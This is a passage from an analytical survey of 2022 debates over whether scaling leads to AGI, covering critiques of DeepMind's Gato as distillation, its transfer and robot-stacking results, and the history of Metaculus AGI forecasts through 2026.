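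In *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?*, Marcus put the chance of needing one at 90%, compared with Alexander's 60%. They differed more about symbols. Marcus put the chance that symbol manipulation would be part of the solution at 80%, and calculated Alexander's figure as 34%. That figure is an upper limit, because Alexander had given 66% to an AGI that both descends from GPT-3's kind of deep learning and needs no deliberate addition of symbols. Some of the remaining 34% therefore belongs to an AGI of an entirely different kind.

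As further evidence, Marcus cited BIG-bench, a newly published study in which 442 authors tested language models on a large collection of tasks. Some abilities had improved with size and others had not, and the authors concluded that progress would require "new approaches, rather than scale alone". Marcus also said he would post a video admitting he was wrong if a GPT-10 that was simply a bigger GPT-3 could read whole novels, watch whole films and answer subtle questions about the characters' motives.

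The bets still depended on what counts as a paradigm shift. Marcus would have counted a system in which a language model was only one component, alongside a memory that could store and retrieve statements. Andrey Kurenkov, a Stanford doctoral student whom Marcus quoted, was nearly 100% sure that a shift was needed because GPT-3 had no external memory. De Freitas, however, considered better memory part of scaling.

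### LeCun's missing concepts

LeCun joined the dispute on 17 May, three days after de Freitas's thread, with a post on Facebook and Twitter. *AGI vs. Human-Level AI* (Choe, 2022) reproduces the text. LeCun denied that AGI exists, since "even humans are specialized", and preferred to speak of human-level AI. He thought researchers were making some progress towards it. He considered scaling necessary but not sufficient, because "we are still missing some fundamental concepts", and said nobody knew how many.

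Most of LeCun's list concerns prediction. He thought a machine should learn how the world works by watching it, as babies do, and learn how its own actions will change it. It should be able to predict the results of a sequence of actions and break a complex task into smaller ones. Because much of the world is unpredictable, it should make its long-term predictions in abstract terms. A driver, for instance, needs to foresee that a car ahead may turn, but not how each leaf beside the road will move. All this had to work with gradient-based learning, the gradual adjustment by which neural networks learn, so LeCun was proposing a different kind of deep learning, while Marcus wanted to combine deep learning with something else.

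This criticism applied well to Gato, because its training never required it to predict what it would see next. Reed and colleagues described predicting images and other observations as possible future work. This would have required only a modest change to the training and would have met part of LeCun's demand, though not the part about abstract prediction.

Six weeks later LeCun published a design, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, in which one module predicts the consequences of possible actions, another scores how bad they would be, and the system searches for the actions with the lowest score. When steering a car, the system can adjust the wheel angle a little at a time in whichever direction lowers the score. At a fork in the road there is nothing useful between left and right, so it may have to try each option separately. LeCun hoped that training would find representations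 in which even such choices could be approached gradually, and left open whether this could cover all human reasoning. New Savanna's author thought it might cover animal reasoning, but not human reasoning without a robust way of handling symbols.

Jürgen Schmidhuber, another pioneer of neural networks, objected that his laboratory had published most of LeCun's main ideas between 1990 and 2015. If he was right, the concepts LeCun considered missing had been available for years and mainly needed better engineering and more computation, which would support de Freitas's case more than LeCun's.

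The Decoder's *General AI through scaling* explained why such lists did not sway scaling advocates. Since the first GPT, larger transformers trained on more data had performed better, sometimes by leaps, without anyone designing each new ability. Alexander likewise argued against Marcus that a network trained hard enough on prediction might learn a model of the world without having a module for it. The same argument applies to LeCun. Neither side could prove its case in 2022, because the largest models described some consequences of actions correctly and got others absurdly wrong.

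### Whether symbols have to be built in

LeCun and Marcus agreed that scaling would not be enough, but they disagreed about symbol manipulation. In *What AI Can Tell Us About Intelligence*, Browning and LeCun described it as a skill that people and machines can learn, as children learn to carry digits in arithmetic. They acknowledged that DALL-E, when asked for a beagle in a pink harness chasing a squirrel, sometimes drew a pink beagle or put the harness on the squirrel. But they regarded symbolic reasoning as a matter of degree, so they saw such mistakes as "hurdles" rather than "walls". Critics had said neural networks had hit a wall when early ones could not compute certain functions, when networks were hard to train, and when they needed too many hand-labelled examples, but researchers had overcome each problem.

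This resembles the induction by de Freitas that Marcus had objected to, but Browning and LeCun drew a narrower conclusion. They defended deep learning, including new designs, and listed the idea that scaling up is enough among "the silliest bits of hype".

Marcus, in *Deep Learning Alone Isn't Getting Us To Human-Like AI*, replied that past success is a poor guide to the future. He pointed out that Minerva, Google's newest model for mathematics, still had trouble multiplying four-digit numbers. His evidence that people do not have to learn symbols from scratch came largely from infants. In his laboratory's experiments, they picked up an abstract pattern from a few examples and recognised it in new ones. He had conceded in 2001 that such experiments do not prove that the ability is innate, and he now wrote that symbol manipulation could "of course" be learned, but he thought a network that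 had learned it would still be a hybrid. The two sides were now much closer than their tone suggested, and Marcus noted that all three writers wanted new ideas.

### What "general" could mean

Pinker made a more radical version of LeCun's complaint about the word "general". In *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!* (Aaronson, 2022), an exchange on Aaronson's blog, he called the concept of general intelligence meaningless. He defined intelligence as the ability to use information to attain a goal in an environment, and argued that there are as many intelligences as there are goals and environments. A clever strategy for winning a basketball game, for example, is a stupid one for losing it on purpose. He also argued that nobody needs the best automatic driver to be a good babysitter. On this view, scaling cannot lead to AGI because there is no such thing, "just better and better gadgets".

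Aaronson, a computer scientist about to spend a year at OpenAI, admitted that he had no definition of superintelligence but offered an example. He argued that if a computer could in principle simulate Einstein's brain, it could also run the simulation a thousand times faster, and most people would call the result superintelligent. Whether anyone could build it was then an engineering question. Pinker answered that "in many areas Einstein was no Einstein", that current AI was not heading in this direction, and that science would still have to wait for experiments.

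Pinker's argument is strong against the idea that intelligence is a single substance that a machine can have more of. It is weaker against AGI in the usual sense, since a system that matched people at most cognitive tasks would count even if its intelligence were a large collection of separate skills. But it raises the question of how many skills such a system would need, and which ones. In *Scaling False Peaks*, an essay for the technology publisher O'Reilly, the software consultant Kevlin Henney (2022) asked whether AGI was simply AI that performs *N* tasks, for some large enough *N*. If so, Gato had reached 604 and DeepMind could add more. Henney doubted that intelligence in nature works like this, and warned that scaling up one dimension of ability might improve only that dimension.

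### False summits and long timelines

Henney's title refers to the lower peaks that climbers mistake for the top of a mountain. In the 1950s, researchers expected translation from Russian to need little more than a dictionary and some stock phrases. In the 1960s, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert gave undergraduates a summer to make a computer identify the objects in front of a camera. Both problems took decades. Henney thought Gato was at best a false summit on the right path, and at worst the top of the wrong mountain.

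The argument depends on his claim that growth usually works only up to a point, after which a system needs a different organisation. Amazon, for example, could not run on larger versions of the spreadsheets that are enough for a small business. This is often true of companies and software, but the analogy does not show where that point is for neural networks. PaLM was more than 4,000 times larger than the first GPT, which had 117 million parameters, and transformers had not fundamentally changed in design between the two. Alexander observed that throughout the previous decade people had expected the trend to break.

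Henney had a stronger argument about efficiency. A person hears and reads roughly a billion words in a lifetime, and a child has heard about ten million before starting to talk. GPT-3 learned from about 300 billion tokens, or more than 200 lifetimes of words. By Henney's figures, training it also took about as much energy as a hundred human brains use in a lifetime. People can usually play a new game after hearing the rules and having a practice round or two. He suggested that the route to AGI might be to scale down, towards systems that learn more from less data.

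Scaling advocates could accept all of this. Alexander allowed that language models might not be doing what humans do but could still become powerful. An inefficient learner can reach a high level if someone can pay for enough data and computation. The objection is stronger for robots than for language models, because recordings of actions are much scarcer than text.

Greene centred his case on the same weakness. In Undark's *The Long Uncertain Road to Artificial General Intelligence* (2022), he argued that an AGI must be able to obtain its own data and work out what matters in it, as a person learns tennis by swinging a racket. He compared transformers to librarians, who are only as good as their libraries. The criticism fits Gato, which learned entirely from recordings, but it is much less convincing as a limit on AI in general. AlphaGo Zero had already generated its own data through self-play,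 and de Freitas's list included learning by acting. However, self-play needs a game with clear rules and a winner, and most of what people learn has neither.

Greene predicted a later arrival for AGI than any other critic. Replying to de Freitas in The Next Web, he feared that AGI was "decades more away — centuries, perhaps", and in June his best guess was the early to middle 2100s. He reasoned that Gato could do things people had once thought only an AGI could do, yet was not an AGI, so each success made AGI look harder to achieve. That may be a reason to distrust old ideas of what AGI requires, but it does not show in which century AGI would arrive. One reader called the estimate staggeringly pessimistic and said that even 2030 was possible. LeCun, who also believed that fundamental ideas were missing, concluded that nobody could predict how long it would take to find them.

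## The case that Gato only compressed existing agents

A third group of readers, most of whom worked in machine learning, expected AI to advance quickly but saw no evidence of it in Gato. They thought DeepMind had copied the skills of existing programs into one network, a process called distillation, and then presented the copy as a generalist.

A machine-learning researcher who writes as nostalgebraist made this argument most fully, in a comment under the LessWrong essay on "subhuman AGI". Nostalgebraist could not tell what the paper was meant to demonstrate, and found the same reaction on the chat server of EleutherAI, a research collective. One regular there said the result was three years overdue.

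### A storage drive full of specialists

Nostalgebraist argued that Gato clearly distils many trained agents into one fairly small set of weights, but clearly does not do anything more, such as using what it learned in one task to do better at another (called transfer).

Without transfer between tasks, Gato is no more general than a storage drive that holds all the specialists, plus a short script that picks one and runs it. Showing Gato a demonstration of the task selects the behavior, as the script would. Training Gato on text is like saving a poor language model on the same drive, which doesn't affect the other specialists.

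Greene had meant much the same by his comparison to a games console, and in The Next Web he called Gato "a bunch of pre-trained, narrow models bundled neatly". This is literally wrong, because Gato has one set of weights and contains none of the original models. But one network can still keep its skills separate. A member of DeepMind's safety team, who had not read the paper in detail, observed on LessWrong that Gato could devote a tenth of its parameters to each type of task, and that 100 million parameters were more than enough for good results on these tasks. Greene inferred that AGI was far away. The practitioners did not. On their reading, Gato contained nothing new, so it gave Greene no more reason to lengthen his timelines than to shorten them.

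Gato learned its 604 tasks from fewer than 604 agents. For the mazes and rooms of DeepMind Lab, Reed and colleagues took one agent that had trained on 18 tasks and recorded it on 255 levels without further training. Gato learned from 254 of these sets of recordings, which made up about two fifths of its tasks. This helps the critics, because a single network was already playing hundreds of levels before Gato existed.

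Nostalgebraist judged Gato by whether a practitioner would ever have a reason to use it. Suppose somebody wants a robot to learn a new task and has all the specialist agents that supplied Gato's training data. They could fine-tune the specialist whose task is most similar. They would not need to train Gato, and each step of fine-tuning would take less compute because the specialists are generally much smaller. Nostalgebraist contrasted Gato with AlphaGo, Chinchilla and CLIP, OpenAI's network for matching images with text, which had all made something possible that was not possible before, or not with the same resources. The prospect that Gato would improve with scale did not answer this objection, since in 2022 anything worth doing improved with scale.

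Gwern replied that the drive might not exist. A network like Gato learns from recordings, and whatever produced them may be lost, owned by someone who won't share it, or too slow to run, like a large search program. The source may also be a person, as in Kokotajlo's example of people flying drones through a warehouse for a while so that a network could learn from their flights. Some programs work only in simulation because they rely on information a real robot lacks. The recordings could even come from agents that act at random, if somebody keeps the few attempts that succeed.

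The BabyAI bot, one source of Gato's training data, is a case of this kind. It relied on hidden information, so it could not play under normal rules. Gato played under those rules and still averaged 93% of the bot's score. Nostalgebraist answered that "agents" had been shorthand for every source of data, and that the dispute was about the control tasks. Most of the sources for those tasks were trained agents that DeepMind already had. Gwern's reply is therefore a good defence of the method but a weaker defence of Gato itself, which DeepMind built mostly from agents it could have used directly.

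### Sourbut's guess about the inside of the network

Oliver Sourbut published a longer critique, *Gato's Generalisation* (2022), on LessWrong the same month. He expected major advances in general-purpose agents that decade or the next, but did not think Gato was a step towards them. He was playing devil's advocate, and warned that his considered view might differ.

Sourbut compared Gato with DQN, the DeepMind program that first learned to play Atari games from the screen in 2013. DQN used a separate network for each game, and even in the improved 2015 version each network had little more than a million parameters. At that size, networks for all 51 games in Gato's main Atari set would together have fewer than 100 million parameters, less than a tenth of Gato's total. DQN also needed only a quarter as much play per game as the specialists that Gato copied. The comparison is a fair warning against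 treating Gato as a small network with surprising abilities. It is a loose comparison of methods, though, because Gato also had to store hundreds of other tasks and the Atari specialists it copied scored far higher than DQN.

Sourbut also guessed that Gato managed so many tasks by learning to recognise each environment from the arrangement of its tokens, then switching to behaviour it had mostly memorised separately for each task. A frame from an Atari game, for example, becomes 20 image patches and calls for one button press, while a simulated body produces a list of joint positions and calls for several motor commands. If one task helped another, he expected the help to come from the same basic processing being useful for both, such as turning images into useful features, and not from any general ability to plan.

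Most of the experiments he proposed would test this account:

- Withhold more than four tasks, including several Atari games, and add some that are unlike anything in the training data. He wrote that any meaningful success on the latter would change his mind substantially.
- Compare the size and running cost of Gato with those of its specialists. If Gato came out ahead, it would be a useful new technique for distillation. He guessed that it would not.
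- Remove all images from the pretraining data, to find out whether its benefit comes mainly from learning to process pictures.
- Train a very simple classifier to identify the current task from the activity in the network's early layers. If this were easy, the network could be using the signatures as a switch.

He thought one explanation was hard to test. A network starts with random weights, and some of its early training only brings them into a range where it learns quickly. Pretraining on almost anything might do this. The network would then learn a new task faster, which would look like transfer of a general skill.

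### What happened on the four withheld tasks

The dispute was largely about the four withheld tasks, each from a different domain. Reed and colleagues fine-tuned networks less than a third of Gato's size on these tasks. One had already trained on all the other data, one only on data from the same domain as the new task, and one only on text and images. The fourth had no earlier training.

| Withheld task | All data | Same domain only | Text and images only |
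|---|---|---|---|
| Swinging up a pole on a cart (Control Suite) | Best result | Second best | No benefit |
| Assembling parts with a simulated arm (Meta-World) | Best result, by a smaller margin | Second best | Harmful |
| Foraging for apples (DeepMind Lab) | Near the maximum score | Near the maximum score | Some benefit |
| Boxing (Atari) | Harmful | Harmful | Harmful |

Benefit and harm here are relative to a network with no earlier training. The comparison between the first two columns of results matters most for the dispute, because if training on everything beats training on the task's own domain, breadth itself has helped. Breadth helped clearly with the pole and slightly with the assembly task. In DeepMind Lab, the network trained only on DeepMind Lab data already scored close to the maximum, so other data could add almost nothing. Reed and colleagues suggested that pretraining did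 harm on Boxing because the game looks too different from the rest of the data.

Nostalgebraist called the paper's transfer results mostly or entirely negative. "Mostly" is defensible, but the first two rows contradict "entirely." At the other extreme, *One Model, Hundreds of Tasks* found it uninteresting that one giant network could do the work of 600 small ones, but fascinating that the fine-tuned network beat networks trained specifically for the task on three of the four new tasks. The result is correct, but those specialized networks were trained only on the same few demonstrations, so beating them shows that pretraining is useful, which nobody in the dispute had denied.

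Sourbut drew a narrower lesson, which fits the table better than either of these. Fine-tuning was fast when the earlier data included closely related tasks and slow when it did not, and unrelated data could do harm. He also objected that the paper described the four tasks as completely new, although the training data contained other tasks from the same domains. He criticised the scoring as well. The team tested each network repeatedly during fine-tuning, averaged five tests at a time and reported the highest average. When scores are noisy, the highest of many averages tends to be too high. This should affect all the variants, so it is unlikely to have reversed the large differences between them, but the smaller differences are less reliable.

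Four tasks, one from each domain, are too few to support a general conclusion about transfer, and Boxing may be especially unrepresentative. *Multi-Game Decision Transformers* (2022) describes another transformer trained on recordings, but only of Atari games. The model played up to 46 games at close to human level and adapted rapidly to new ones when fine-tuned. Training on Atari games can evidently help a model learn an unfamiliar one, even though it did not help the smaller version of Gato with Boxing.

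Fine-tuning changes the network's weights, and a person has to decide to do it. Nostalgebraist thought that a real AGI, even a weak one, would know how to fine-tune itself or do something equivalent. GPT-3 could often pick up a new text task from a few examples in its input, with no change to its weights. When Reed and colleagues gave Gato examples of new environments in the same way, it did not do significantly better than with no examples. They attributed this to the limit of 1,024 tokens on its input. That explanation is plausible, so the failure is weak evidence about what Gato could do with a longer input. But their paper contains no evidence that Gato could learn a new task from examples alone.

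### Ten demonstrations and a weak expert

The robot results, on which the "subhuman AGI" essay had relied, looked better for Gato. After fine-tuning on ten recorded episodes of an "expert" program stacking the test blocks, Gato matched the expert in simulation and on the real arm. With 100 or 1,000 episodes it outperformed the expert, and with 5,000 its performance dropped slightly. The essay's author took the expert to be one of the best specialist programs.

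Nostalgebraist objected that the "expert" Gato matched was a mediocre policy. It came from *How to Spend Your Robot Time* (Lee, Devin and colleagues, 2022), a DeepMind study that aimed to improve on it, so Gato had only made a start by matching it after ten episodes. The policy had learned to stack in simulation, with shapes other than the test blocks. On the real robot, it succeeded less than 40% of the time with three of the five sets of blocks and averaged 58% across all five. In simulation, it averaged 59%, while a second policy that had practised with the test blocks averaged 75%.

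Before any fine-tuning, Gato already stacked these blocks about half the time. If the two sets of trials are comparable, it had to gain only about eight percentage points to match the expert's success rate.

Even so, Gato needed very little data. Lee and colleagues also beat the expert with ordinary offline reinforcement learning, which learns from recordings but gives more weight to actions that turned out well. That method averaged 70% on the real robot, but it used 35,000 recorded episodes for each set of blocks. A robot needs nearly a day to record 1,000 episodes, so each set took about five weeks of robot time. Gato's ten episodes would take less than 15 minutes.

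Gato had a head start because it had already learned from recordings of red blocks being stacked on blue ones. An appendix to the Gato paper suggests that the several hundred other tasks did not help. When the team repeated the simulated stacking test with 364-million-parameter networks that had different earlier training, the one trained only on stacking did best overall. This is the strongest evidence in the paper for nostalgebraist's distillation argument, since it concerns the result that had impressed people most.

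In a second robot test, Reed and colleagues tested Gato on stacking a blue block on a green one, although all its stacking data showed red on blue. There were no recordings of a program doing this, so people steered the arm by hand and recorded 500 demonstrations in 2 hours and 45 minutes. After the team fine-tuned Gato on these demonstrations and some simulated examples, it succeeded in 60% of attempts on the real robot. A network trained from scratch on the blue-on-green data succeeded once in 200 attempts, or 0.5%. It usually moved towards the blue block and sometimes picked it up, but almost never completed a stable stack.

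This answers part of the storage-drive objection. The demonstrations came from people, as Gwern and Kokotajlo had said they could, and no specialist on the drive could have done the task without further training. But some of those specialists could already grasp and stack blocks. A fair comparison would have fine-tuned one of them on the same 500 demonstrations, and the team did not report such a test. The gap between 60% and 0.5% shows that earlier training on block stacking helps a great deal, but not that training on Atari helps.

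### Atari alone against everything at once

If tasks helped each other, one might expect a network trained on all of them to beat one trained on a single domain. But in Atari, the network trained only on Atari beat the average human in 44 of 51 games, while Gato did so in 23. In the seven games where the Atari-only network fell short, the agents that supplied the recordings were also below the human average. The Atari-only network therefore beat the average human in exactly the games where those agents had, which is what one would expect from good distillation.

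It was reasonable for the Gato team to infer from this gap that a larger Gato might do better, although Sourbut listed the inference among his examples of motivated reasoning. A network that has to store hundreds of other tasks has less room for each game. Atari's main set also made up only about a tenth of Gato's training mix, so the specialist probably had much more practice at it. Either would lower Gato's scores even if the tasks didn't interfere with each other. But removing these disadvantages would at most let a larger network catch up with the specialist, and Gato would need transfer from other tasks to overtake it.

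The team also trained a 79-million-parameter network, a fifteenth of Gato's size, on recordings of specialist agents performing the 50 Meta-World tasks. It succeeded 96.6% of the time on average, so distillation within one domain worked very well even in a small network. Sourbut thought the paper would have been easier to defend if DeepMind had presented it as research on distillation.

### Whether so small a network should have shown transfer

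Kokotajlo agreed with much of this. Gato was about what he had expected from earlier progress, and he thought people were right to be alarmed about AGI but should have been alarmed already. He would have been a bit surprised to find much transfer in a network this small, trained on so few tasks. He expected transfer to appear as networks grew and trained for longer on more tasks. A collection of separate specialists would then fall behind, because specialists cannot share what each has learned. A commenter on *DeepMind’s generalist AI, Gato*, an explainer on the Effective Altruism Forum, likewise did not think ambiguous transfer in so small a model counted against the approach. The commenter added that Gato could learn new tasks without starting again, since mixing old recordings into the new training would keep it from forgetting earlier tasks.

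The argument that a larger Gato would transfer better had a precedent in language models, where larger networks had proved better at applying what they had learned to tasks they had not practised. But if good transfer in a small network counts in favour of the method and poor transfer does not count against it, no result from the Gato experiments could have been evidence against the method.

Nostalgebraist accepted that transfer between distant tasks might improve with size, and that some evidence supported this, but disagreed about how to use a larger budget. A developer can pretrain on one closely related task, on a family of similar tasks, or on everything available. Gato took the broadest approach. Nostalgebraist thought the best choice was somewhere in the middle, because training on unrelated tasks uses computation that could have gone into training on more data from related ones.

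The two sides could have tested this by measuring how the advantage of breadth changes with size. It can be written as

G(N) = S_all(N) − S_same(N)

Here S_all(N) is the score on a new task, after fine-tuning, of a network with N parameters trained on everything. S_same(N) is the score of a network of the same size trained only on the task's domain, with the same amount of computation. At 364 million parameters, Reed and colleagues found that G was clearly positive for the pole task, slightly positive for the assembly task, about zero in DeepMind Lab and negative for block stacking. Kokotajlo's view implies that G rises with N until it is positive for most tasks. If G stayed near or below zero as N grew, nostalgebraist would be right that the extra tasks did not help.

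DeepMind compared different kinds of pretraining at one network size, and three network sizes after one kind of pretraining, but did not vary the two together. Its results therefore do not show whether larger networks benefit more from pretraining on other tasks. Larger networks did learn to stack from fewer demonstrations, but networks trained only on stacking might have improved just as much with size. Later agents do not settle the question either. The agent in *From Multimodal LLMs to Generalist Embodied Agents* (2024) outperformed Gato in many settings, but it was built on a pretrained model of language and images and also trained with reinforcement learning, so its lead could have several causes.

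A rising G would not have completely satisfied nostalgebraist, because fine-tuning an existing specialist might still have been cheaper. Kokotajlo replied that nostalgebraist's question, whether anyone should use such a network, was definitely not the one he cared about. He wanted to know what these networks would eventually be able to do.

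## How AGI dates on Metaculus moved in 2022

In 2022 the most widely quoted AGI dates came from Metaculus, a website where volunteers forecast events and earn points for accuracy. The site has two main AGI questions, one about a "weakly general" system and one about a "general" system. Their dates have often been more than ten years apart, and people have quoted both as the date of AGI. On 12 April 2022, for example, Leong (2022) announced in *6 Year Decrease of Metaculus AGI Prediction* that Metaculus expected the first AGI in 2036, which was the date for the weak question.

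### How many forecasts become one date

Nobody buys or sells anything on Metaculus, so it is not a prediction market. On a question about a date, each user draws a probability curve over the possible dates, and the site combines the curves:

F(t) = Σ wᵢFᵢ(t) / Σ wᵢ

Here Fᵢ(t) is the probability that user *i* gives to the event happening by date t, and wᵢ is the weight of that user's latest forecast. The community median is the date at which F(t) reaches one half.

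Metaculus gives recent forecasts more weight. It ranks forecasts from oldest to newest and gives the *n*th a weight proportional to e^√n. On a question with N forecasters, about √N new forecasts are enough to move the combined forecast substantially, which is roughly 17 for a question with 300 forecasters.

The result can therefore move even when nobody has changed their mind. In Metaculus's example of a yes-or-no question, Alex says 80% and Bailey says 60%, so the community forecast is 70%. When Cedar joins with 20%, the forecast falls to 60%.

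Newcomers can have a much larger effect on the AGI questions, because forecasters spread their probability over many decades. On 20 April 2022, the combined forecast on the general question gave a 25% chance of AGI before 2032 and a 50% chance before 2045. If newcomers with a fifth of the total weight put all their probability before 2035, and the older forecasts' probability between 2032 and 2045 was spread evenly over those years, the median would move from 2045 to mid-2038.

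Basil Halperin, commenting on Leong's post, pointed out that the number of forecasters on the weak question had risen from 284 to 354 in a month that spring. If those 70 newcomers had been the last 70 people to forecast, they would have held about seven eighths of the weight while making up a fifth of the forecasters. Their real share was probably smaller, since existing users who revised their forecasts would also have moved up the ranking. Halperin argued that the median alone doesn't show whether forecasters had changed their minds or the group of forecasters had changed.

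### What the two questions require

The weak AGI question is about when somebody will publicly announce a single system that can pass four tests. In the comments on Leong's *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10* (2023), Erich Grunewald quoted the criteria for a reader who thought GPT-4 was already more than "weak". The system must be able to:

- reliably pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize, which was for typed conversation;
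- score at least 90% on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, which tests whether a system knows what a pronoun refers to (in "the trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big", "it" has to be the trophy);
- match the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college admission test, working from images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data;
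- learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge from the screen and explore all 24 rooms, with the equivalent of less than 100 hours of play.

The general AI question also requires a single system to pass four tests, all of them harder. The system must pass a two-hour Turing test in which the judges do their best to expose the machine and participants can exchange images and audio as well as text. It must average 90% on a large multiple-choice exam, with at least 75% in every subject. It must solve 90% of the interview-level problems in APPS, a collection of programming exercises, on the first attempt. It must also assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4 racing car, or an equivalent, given suitable robot hardware and written instructions.

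A system could pass every test on either list without being AGI in the ordinary sense. Ryan Carey warned in a comment on Leong's 2022 post that the weak question's four tasks were "already almost solved" and that a system could do them all without being able to automate all human work. A year later, David Mathers argued that the tests in both questions matter little in themselves, and that forecasters only presume that passing them goes along with having the abilities people care about.

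The criteria could also exclude a system that was far better than people at most intellectual work, just because nobody had tried it on Montezuma's Revenge within the limit on playing time. The model car requirement makes the general question stricter than the usual definition of AGI, which covers only cognitive tasks. As Leong noted in 2023, both dates are for a public announcement, which may come some time after the system exists.

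Metaculus forecasts on related questions have not always been consistent. *Do short timelines impact the tractability of 80k's advice* expressed puzzlement that the site forecast general AI for 2038, 11 years after weak AGI, but expected superintelligence about ten months after the first AGI. A similar mismatch remained in 2026. A Metaculus listing from after mid-May of that year gives September 2027 for weak AGI and superintelligence 28 months later, in January 2030, which is ten months before the date for general AI. Medians do not strictly add up in this way, and far fewer people had answered the superintelligence question, but a superintelligent system could presumably assemble a model car, as the general AI question requires.

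### The dates from 2020 to 2026

Most of the readings below survive because people recorded them at the time. Leong's two posts and the comments on the first cover 2020, 2021, 12 April 2022 and March 2023. Alexander's *Mantic Monday 4/18/22* (2022) gives the weak question's reading on 18 April 2022, and New Savanna's *Is the world coming to an end in 2033?* (2022) has readings of it until December. Both questions appear side by side in an answer to Gaensbauer's *What are the numbers in mind for the super-short AGI timelines* (2022) and in Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (2023). The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* gives the mid-2023 reading and the rough figure for early 2020.

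| Date of reading | Weak AGI question | General AI question |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2020 | about 2051 | |
| August and November 2020 | 2032 | |
| October 2021 | 2047 | |
| Early 2022 | about 2042 | |
| 12 April 2022 | 2036 | |
| 18 April 2022 | 2033 | |
| 20 April 2022 | 6 February 2032 | 2045 |
| 21 April 2022 | 30 January 2032 | |
| 19 June 2022 | 9 January 2029 | |
| 3 July 2022 | 21 March 2029 | |
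| July 2022 (day unknown) | | 28 June 2036 |
| September 2022 | | 30 July 2043 |
| 31 October 2022 | 2028 | 2040 |
| 9 December 2022 | 30 October 2027 | |
| 24 March 2023 | 2025 | about 2033 |
| Mid-2023 | January 2026 | |
| 2026, after mid-May | 3 September 2027 | 8 November 2030 |

The median date on the weak question fell most steeply before DeepMind presented Gato on 12 May 2022. It moved about ten years earlier between early 2022 and 21 April, mostly within a few weeks. On the afternoon of 19 April, it went from November 2032 to June 2032 in less than three hours. Alexander called the fall the sharpest correction in the question's two-year history and connected it with DALL-E 2, PaLM and Chinchilla, but noted that the date had been about as early in 2020.

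Between 21 April and 19 June, the closest readings before and after Gato's announcement, the median date moved three years earlier. Commenters on Jotto999's *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records* (2022), an essay published on 20 May, took it for granted that Metaculus had moved a lot because of Gato. Because the readings are more than eight weeks apart, they don't show how much of the change came in the days after the announcement. The change was smaller than the one in April, which had only brought the median back to its 2020 level, but it made the June median earlier than any previous reading in the table.

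The weak question then changed little for the rest of the year. The general question's median moved from 2045 in April to 2036 in July, then back to 2043 by September. The July and September figures are probably near the extremes, and a user who looked in July would have come away with a very different idea of AGI timelines from one who looked in September. Comparing the general question's 2045 in April with the weak question's 2029 in June gives a fall of 16 years, but most of that is due to the difference between the two sets of tests.

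In March 2023, ten days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the weak question's median was only a little over two years away. That date passed without an announcement that met the criteria, and the median moved later again. In the 2026 listing it was 3 September 2027, less than two months from its December 2022 date. The general question's median moved about ten years earlier between October 2022 and the 2026 listing, which reduced the gap between the two medians from 12 years to about three. Neither question had resolved by then. Forecasters were still far from certain, with the middle half of the probability running from September 2026 to November 2029 for the weak question and from March 2028 to October 2036 for the general one.

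Metaculus also had a companion question, *As of July 1, 2022, when will top forecasters expect the first…* (2020). Its 81 participants predicted what date for AGI the site's best forecasters would give on 1 July 2022. When the question closed on 26 April, the median answer was May 2035, and the participants gave a 25% chance to any date before May 2031. The question resolved to June 2030.

That result doesn't belong in either column of the table because it reflects only top forecasters, not the whole community. It is much closer to the weak question's date that week, March 2029, than to the general question's 2036. If it did follow the weak question, the participants' forecast of May 2035 was already about three years too late when their question closed, so part of their error came from not accounting for the change in April.

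### What other forecasters expected

Other groups gave their own dates within a few months of these readings, though each had its own definition:

| Forecasters | Date of forecast | What they forecast | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, weak question | 31 October 2022 | Four tests | 2028 |
| Metaculus, general question | 31 October 2022 | Four harder tests | 2040 |
| Tournament experts | 31 October 2022 | "Advanced AI": four tests of intermediate difficulty | 2046 |
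| Tournament superforecasters | 31 October 2022 | The same | 2060 |
| Samotsvety | 21 January 2023 | Passing an adversarial Turing test against a very knowledgeable person | 2041 |
| Machine-learning researchers | Summer 2022 | Machines that outperform people at every task | 2059 |

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament over four months in 2022. Its 169 participants included 80 superforecasters, people with an excellent record on shorter-term questions, and 89 experts on AI and other global risks. They worked in teams, wrote out their reasons and could win prizes for good ones. They had to forecast "advanced AI", defined as a system that could pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test, answer questions in many fields, solve interview-level programming problems and learn Montezuma's Revenge in 100 hours of play.

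Hadshar describes these criteria as stronger than those of the weak question and weaker than those of the general one. Somebody who agreed with Metaculus should therefore have chosen a date between 2028 and 2040. The experts' median was 2046 and the superforecasters' was 2060, so different definitions cannot explain the gap. The superforecasters expected slower progress, although they were very unsure of the date, with a 90% range from 2035 to 2120.

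Definitions made an even bigger difference within the tournament than between the groups. In a survey after it ended, superforecasters gave only a 13% chance of AGI by 2070, when AGI meant cheap AI that could fully replace human labour or change the world as much as that would. They had given a 50% chance of "advanced AI" by 2060. Evidently they thought a system could pass the four tests and still be a long way from doing people's jobs, as Carey had argued about the weak question. Some of their answers were inconsistent, however. About 38% of the superforecasters agreed that AGI would arise within 50 years, but only about 26% put the chance of AGI by 2070 at 50% or more.

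Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a strong record, gave dates closer to those on Metaculus. The group defined AGI as a system that could pass an adversarial Turing test against a person who is more knowledgeable than 95% of the population and can consult experts. Members were told to follow the spirit of this definition rather than the letter. In January 2023, the group put the chance of AGI at 31% by 2030 and 63% by 2050 (Samotsvety, 2023). The average of eight members' median dates was 2041, with a range from 2034 to 2060. Six of the eight chose 2039 or earlier, and the other two made the average later.

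Timelines were also shortening outside Metaculus. In its previous public forecast, the group Samotsvety had given AGI a 32% chance by late 2042. A short time later, it gave about 50% by 2041. Its members attributed the change to spending more time thinking about the subject and using the latest AI systems, among other things.

DeepMind's leaders expected AGI even sooner than most of these groups did. According to the answer to Gaensbauer, posted three weeks before the Gato announcement, co-founder Shane Legg gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2030, and Hassabis expected it in 10 to 20 years.

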